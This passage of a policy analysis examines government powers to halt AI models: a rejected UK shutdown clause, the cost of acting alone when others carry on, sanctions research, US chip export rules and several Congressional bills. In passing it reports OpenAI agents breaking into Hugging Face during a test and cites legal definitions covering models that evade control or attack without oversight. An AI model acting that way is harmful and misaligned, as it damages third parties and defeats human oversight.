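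The text provides no money or staff, but this is little evidence of its sponsors' intentions, because backbench MPs generally cannot commit public funds. Lord Tarassenko's amendments to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers might have supplied some of the missing expertise.

A bigger weakness is the clause's use of "may", which would allow ministers to make regulations creating the power but not require them to. If Parliament passed the clause and ministers did nothing, Britain would have a well-known kill switch that no one could legally use. There is also no record of the power being used, because it has never existed.

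The proposal has both practical and symbolic aims, as Baldwin would expect. The campaign group behind it wrote rules for secure communication channels, which it would not have needed if it wanted only publicity. The group also wanted the word "superintelligent" in an act of Parliament.

The rejection is hard to reconcile with the claim that leaders want powers mainly for show. In the week of the decision, an Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone was in the news, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham acknowledged risks to national security. He could easily have signalled concern by accepting a power he never had to use. Perhaps he worried that a minister who holds an emergency power must explain after every incident why he did not use it. Burnham did make a politically safer gesture by giving his AI safety minister a seat at the Cabinet table. But the government may simply have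 believed its stated reasons for the rejection.

### What Parliament was left with

Five weeks after the rejection, the government proposed its own addition to the bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government proposed it on October 19 to learn how AI security incidents occur and prevent repeats, and detailed regulations will follow after consultation. According to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the addition would allow very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

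These are powers to investigate, so they would not stop an attack in progress. They could still matter for a later shutdown power, because a minister would need information from the companies to judge whether a trigger had been met. The government had also asked its cybersecurity center and the AI Security Institute to plan how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Such planning is a better sign of serious intent than a speech, because it costs money and wins few votes.

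Meanwhile, Sobel introduced a separate bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development and use of superintelligent AI in Britain. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) notes that the bill would also monitor and restrict the resources needed to build such systems, so it would cover the training stage, which his shutdown clause mostly did not cover. Its second reading was scheduled for November 13, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

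On November 18, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of a "power to stop" as one of ten gaps in British AI law. The committee's members come from three parties and include Chris Bloore, a Labour MP who had signed Sobel's amendment.

MPs debated the cybersecurity bill again in late November. According to Jack Miller in LBC's *Cyber security*, the bill by then contained a clause on AI agents that lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" causes an incident. Miller, whose company monitors its own AI agents, complains that the clause doesn't cover near misses, which companies would report voluntarily if at all. When Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

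## Whether a government will restrict its own AI industry alone

When the British government rejected a shutdown power in September 2026, one of its reasons was that people elsewhere could still develop and misuse the blocked models. Leakage is the share of a restriction's benefit that a country loses because others continue the restricted activity. If a country withdraws a model that criminals use for hacking, and they switch to a foreign model that lets them do 70% as much damage, leakage is 0.7.

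### When acting alone is worth the cost

A restriction with high leakage can still be worthwhile if it costs little. On a simple view, a government should act alone when

(1 − *L*) × *D* > *C*

where *D* is the harm the restriction would avert if nobody else carried on, *L* is leakage and *C* is the cost at home. The table applies this rule to four invented cases in which *D* is 100.

| Case | Leakage (*L*) | Cost (*C*) | Harm averted | Worth acting? |
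|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, high leakage | 0.7 | 40 | 30 | No |
| Alone, moderate leakage | 0.5 | 40 | 50 | Yes |
| With a partner country | 0.2 | 40 | 80 | Yes |
| Alone, brief order | 0.9 | 5 | 10 | Yes |

If acting alone has a cost of 40, it is worthwhile only when leakage is below 0.6. If the cost is 5, as with a brief order, it is worthwhile with leakage up to 0.95. The June 2026 order against Anthropic resembled the brief order because it covered two models and lasted 18 days.

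The table makes brief orders look better than they are, however, because a shorter restriction usually averts less harm. If *D* fell to 40, the brief order would avert only 4 and would no longer be worth its cost. A brief order makes most sense when the developer can fix the problem before the order ends.

How much leakage a restriction causes depends on the danger. Leakage is low when an AI system attacks from a local data center, because a shutdown ends the attack. If the danger is that a model helps criminals find security flaws, they can switch to a foreign model with the same ability.

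Leakage also grows with the length of a restriction. If foreign developers are nine months behind, a three-month halt on a new capability loses almost nothing to them, but a two-year halt gives them 15 months in which only they can offer it. A country with a lead therefore loses less from a short restriction than from a permanent one.

Leakage could even exceed 1 if careless foreign developers took over the market. The restriction would then cause more harm than it averted, and it would not be justified even if it had no other drawbacks. People who warn against slowing down alone often seem to have this worst case in mind.

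### What the rule leaves out

Officials have to guess *L*, *D* and *C*, which the rule treats as known. Suppose they think leakage is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. On average the restriction would avert 40, exactly what it costs, so they have no reason to act. If a trial restriction cost 5 and revealed the true leakage, the government could continue only when leakage was 0.3, for a net gain of 30. That would happen half the time, so the trial would be worth 15 on average, three times its cost. A short trial won't always reveal leakage, but officials would learn something from whether users switched to foreign models within weeks.

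The rule also leaves out what politicians might gain from acting. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports a November 2026 exit poll in which 56% of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. But people can oppose a data center because of its electricity and water use without wanting the government to stop a model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a more relevant poll, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. A leader might then restrict a model partly for the symbolic value, even when leakage was high.

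Other governments may retaliate. An ally whose companies lose access to an American model may start buying elsewhere, and a rival may respond to a chip export ban with its own trade ban. These losses belong in *C*, but officials can only estimate them beforehand.

A restriction can also affect later leakage by setting an example. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practices spread between AI companies because rivals copy whatever attracts recruits and customers. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages others to race by competing at the frontier. The effect of a government's example is just as uncertain, since other countries might follow it or their developers might speed up to take advantage.

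### Sanctions by one country and by several

Sanctions researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. When one country stops trading with a target, others may take over the trade. Early writers assumed that sanctions could work only if countries cooperated. Walentek's *Instrumental or Symbolic?* reviews later statistical studies, many of which found multilateral sanctions no more effective than unilateral ones, and perhaps less so.

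In a 1992 study of 99 sanctions, Lisa Martin found that international organizations were crucial to cooperation between countries, and that countries cooperated more when the sanctions were costly. Perhaps a government that accepts a cost convinces its partners that it is serious.

Researchers offered three explanations for the poor results of multilateral sanctions. One, which Drezner argued in 2000, is that coalitions tend to fall apart because each member can profit by trading with the target again. An international organization can watch for members that do this, but without one, the main country imposing the sanctions may do better alone.

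In 2002, Anne Miers and T. Clifton Morgan expected a coalition making one demand to do better than a single country. If a coalition makes several demands, its members may disagree about which concessions are enough, so they need an international organization to hold them together.

Countries may also build coalitions mostly for very serious disputes, where the target has the most reason to resist. Multilateral sanctions would then fail more often even if cooperation helped in every case.

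In 2009, by contrast, Navin Bapat and Morgan found that multilateral sanctions were more effective on average, especially in disputes over security. They used 888 cases from an earlier version of the TIES dataset. Multilateral sanctions worked best when the coalition had a single demand or acted through an international organization, as Miers and Morgan had expected. The later, larger version of the dataset confirmed the overall advantage. The result on multiple demands is less certain because it rests on few multilateral cases.

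Walentek attributes the change mainly to better data. Much of the earlier debate relied on the small collection that had almost no cases ending at the threat stage. Jentleson (2000), in *Economic Sanctions and Post-Cold War Conflicts*, warns that such a gap can bias the results. The gap might have hidden some of the benefit of cooperation, since a target may give in sooner when several countries threaten it.

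Jentleson also criticizes how that collection measured success. Its compilers scored each case from 1 to 4 for the outcome and from 1 to 4 for the sanctions' contribution, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A case scored 4 and 2 was therefore a failure, but raising the 2 to a 3 would have made it a success. In a small collection, a few such changes could alter the comparison between unilateral and multilateral sanctions. TIES also relies on researchers' judgments, but it has so many cases that each judgment matters less.

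Walentek then uses game theory to explain why countries cooperate at all. In his model, a country that imposes sanctions pays *c* and gives its partner a benefit *b*. If both act, each gains *b* − *c*. A country that acts alone loses *c*, while its partner gains *b* for free. If they meet only once, neither will act. If they expect to meet again, each can punish the other for defecting, and cooperation can last when

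*w* ≥ *c* / *b*

where *w* is the chance of another encounter. With a benefit of 100 and a cost of 40, that chance must be at least 40%. A good reputation can have the same effect between countries that have never worked together. In the TIES data, countries were more likely to join multilateral sanctions if they had a record of observing them and had spent longer in the organization that coordinated them. Walentek concludes that governments cooperate mainly to make sanctions work.

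A government that restricts its own AI companies may be in a better position than a country in this model, because it gets some of the benefit itself. In the invented case with a partner, the two countries' restrictions together avert 80 units of harm. If the partner's restriction alone would avert 30, joining averts another 50, which is more than the 40 the government would lose by restricting its companies, so it should join. But if the partner's restriction alone would avert 50, joining adds only 30, and the government would do better to leave its own companies unrestricted while the partner restricts its companies.

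Cooperation probably helps, but only if the partners keep to it. The sanctions evidence is less useful for predicting whether an AI developer will comply, because sanctions often fail when a foreign government refuses to give in, whereas Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours. The main doubt about restricting a domestic developer is whether its compliance reduces the danger.

### Restricting Chinese companies instead

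The United States has been more willing to restrict its rivals than its own AI industry. Chinese companies already needed a US license to receive advanced AI chips, but they could rent computing power from data centers in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts such rentals.

The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere that will supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 design, and far fewer than a company would use to train a frontier model. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked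 data centers.

The rule also covers chips that an operator bought before it took on Chinese customers. Data centers that already supplied such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

The department had long treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, so officials controlled the chips instead. A data center in Malaysia may need a license because of how it uses American hardware, so the department doesn't have to argue that renting out computing power is itself an export.

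Leakage here comes from other chip suppliers and from countries that let buyers evade the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security added license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. It also warned that countries that tolerate evasion might face import restrictions or stricter treatment under US export rules. In her 1992 study, Martin described this route to cooperation, in which a powerful country forces its partners to join. The United States did not need other countries' consent to issue the rule, but it is threatening penalties to get their help.

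The cost at home falls mainly on companies that sell or rent out chips, and the rule makes some concessions to business. Companies with American headquarters can avoid the new license requirement in the five countries if they meet reporting conditions. The limit on remote computing exempts the commercial recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. This resembles a 2014 finding by Elena McLean and Taehee Whang, cited by Walentek, that exporters seem able to lobby for exceptions to sanctions.

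Domestic politics may have helped too. Nvidia faced a scandal over its dealings with Megaspeed, a major customer and Singapore-based data-center company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the scandal led members of both parties to press for stricter chip controls. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau's leadership may have been less eager, since its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had told Congress in July that more regulation did not necessarily mean more security.

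A ban on chip exports to rivals costs American companies sales but can preserve the American lead in AI, while a restriction on American models gives up some of that lead, at least temporarily. The two policies can also support each other, because a country that keeps chips from its rivals will lose less of its lead if it slows its own companies down.

### Can the leading country afford to slow down?

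Amodei argues that a government can restrict its own AI industry alone. He says stricter export controls would preserve the US lead over China and give American companies room to develop their models more carefully, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He wants the US government to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to foreign data centers.

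In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. His second essay, published on November 30, proposed five rules for legislation:

- companies would assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it;
- government agencies or licensed testers would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones;
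- outside evaluators would have access similar to an employee's;
- a powerful new model could not help to build its successors for 60 to 90 days;
- the government could stop training or deployment if capabilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to his figures in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the top American laboratories are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay can therefore use up much of one company's lead over its American competitors, but only about an eighth to a quarter of the country's lead over China.

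The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If the most it could have achieved was six weeks, 93% to 95% of the possible postponement is lost. Competitors' continued work accounts for only part of that loss, because Anthropic is also continuing smaller-scale research. The estimate leaves out any benefit from the security and alignment work Anthropic is doing during the delay.

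A law would lose less to leakage than a voluntary delay because it could cover every American developer at once. Amodei welcomed voluntary promises such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence but argued that a single company backing out could put the public at risk. A national law can prevent leakage between American companies without any foreign government's help. Chinese developers would then be the main source, and they would need months to catch up.

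President Trump has taken the opposite view, that acting alone hands the lead to others. InfoCom reports that he has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for milder rules. After the heads of several leading companies backed a slowdown in September, he asked on social media when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", as quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

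Trump and Amodei agree that the lead over China matters. Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. They disagree about whether the United States should give up some of its lead to be more cautious. The warning about China is persuasive against a halt of several years, but much less so against one of six weeks. Amodei's proposed waiting period falls between the two. If it delayed progress by its full length, it would use up a third to a half of a six-month lead. The actual loss should be smaller because researchers could keep working with older models, but it could add up if the wait applied to successive models.

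Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. One argument for a country to act alone is that even a small reduction in the danger could be valuable. If *D* were 1,000 instead of 100, a restriction costing 40 would be worthwhile even at 90% leakage. But if a single uncontrolled system anywhere could cause the whole disaster, and other countries were sure to build one, leakage would be close to 100%. A larger *D* would then do little to justify acting alone, although a delay could still be useful if researchers used the time to make AI safer.

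On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more collective proposal, calling for standards to keep people in control of the future. According to The Next Web, they wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. An agreement between companies could reduce leakage across borders if Chinese developers joined, but without a law, any company could leave.

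A third position is that each country should first create the legal power to stop its own developers and then use it together with others. No prominent company or politician in the American debate appears to have made this case in full. It has some logic, because a government that cannot legally stop training runs has little to offer in a negotiation about stopping them. A power that isn't worth using alone, as in the invented case with 70% leakage, may also become worth using once a partner has the same power. But officials could always cite the lack of a partner as a reason to do nothing.

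### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three broad bills on frontier AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal backing. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Two House Democrats and one Republican are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models.

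The table uses the July text of FRONTIER.

| Bill | Trigger | Who decides | What it can stop | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary | Development, internal use or release | Orders bind on delivery and expire after 45 or 90 days |
| MONITOR | Any planned release of an advanced model | New Commerce Department regulator | Release | The model waits for approval |
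| SAFE AI | Failure to meet government safety standards, or a serious and immediate danger | Commerce secretary; CAISI for limits on growth | Release, and overly fast growth in capabilities | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |

The bills differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. MONITOR keeps an advanced model off the market until the government approves it, while FRONTIER's emergency power leaves the model available until the secretary issues an order. An official who fears blame for a mistake may prefer to wait, which would block the model under MONITOR but leave it available under FRONTIER. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach to new models.

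The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a high bar for an order. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition takes only limited account of leakage. It excludes information that people could get elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. The secretary could therefore arguably suspend an American model even if a Chinese one gave the same information.

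The emergency process would be more orderly than the one Lutnick used in June. The secretary would have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explained in writing why the danger was too urgent for that. Every order would have to include the criteria for lifting it. Congress would receive a copy within three days, and the public would eventually see the final orders.

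But a developer would still struggle to get a quick court ruling. The secretary could start with a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within the department, but courts generally could not intervene until there was a final order. The June order lasted 18 days, so under FRONTIER it could still have ended before any judge could rule on it, as it did in reality.

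SAFE goes furthest of the three bills and is the closest to Amodei's proposals. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The bill's sponsors describe its emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

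The 18-month delay before most of SAFE's measures apply is longer than the American lead over China, by Amodei's figures. A company could release several new models in that time. The emergency power would help if officials recognized a danger, but most of the testing that might reveal one would come later.

Anthropic privately circulated a much weaker bill in October. The draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. After the June order, Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. In November, Amodei called for the government to be able to block training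 and deployment, which appears to go further than the draft.

A judge would slow the government down but could also catch mistakes and abuse. A Freedom Bunker article reports a related objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei's plan did nothing to control the officials who would hold the switch. It also quotes his concern that large companies could afford to shape the rules in their favor.

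### Designs that make use more likely

An automatic trigger reduces the temptation to wait. Amodei's 60- to 90-day waiting period would begin when a company finished a powerful model, so no official would have to declare an emergency first. MONITOR's approval requirement works similarly. But automatic rules also apply when leakage is high and the restriction does little good. They also need a measure that companies can't easily game, and Kaplan thought perplexity would be easy to game.

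Small details in a legal trigger can exclude the incidents it is meant to cover. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a test with an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, so the power might not have covered it.

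A deadline can also weaken a strict requirement. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models for 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a similar design in another proposal because that proposal's strength would depend on how many models the testing agency had the staff to assess. The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but it would also let Congress weaken the restriction just by underfunding the agency.

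Expiry dates probably make a first order more likely and a long restriction less likely. An official risks less by stopping a model for 45 days than indefinitely. Under FRONTIER, a final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by finding again that the danger exists. To keep a model offline for a year, the secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. These limits are useful for preventing restrictions from outlasting their purpose, but they also give a developer a reason to wait and hope that officials lose interest.

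A law could address leakage directly with a clause that delays its limits until other states adopt equivalent ones. Congress might, for example, limit training runs only once China had done the same. Hashim and colleagues describe no such clause in any of the three bills. In the invented cases, a country with 70% leakage would refuse to act alone but could safely promise to act if a partner did too. If both countries passed such laws, they would have to avoid each waiting for the other to go first, perhaps by starting both limits on the same day.

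The clause would work only if each country could tell whether the other was complying. A government can check whether a foreign model is on sale by trying to buy access to it. Finding a secret training run in a foreign data center is much harder, and a country that suspected one would have a reason to let its own companies start again.
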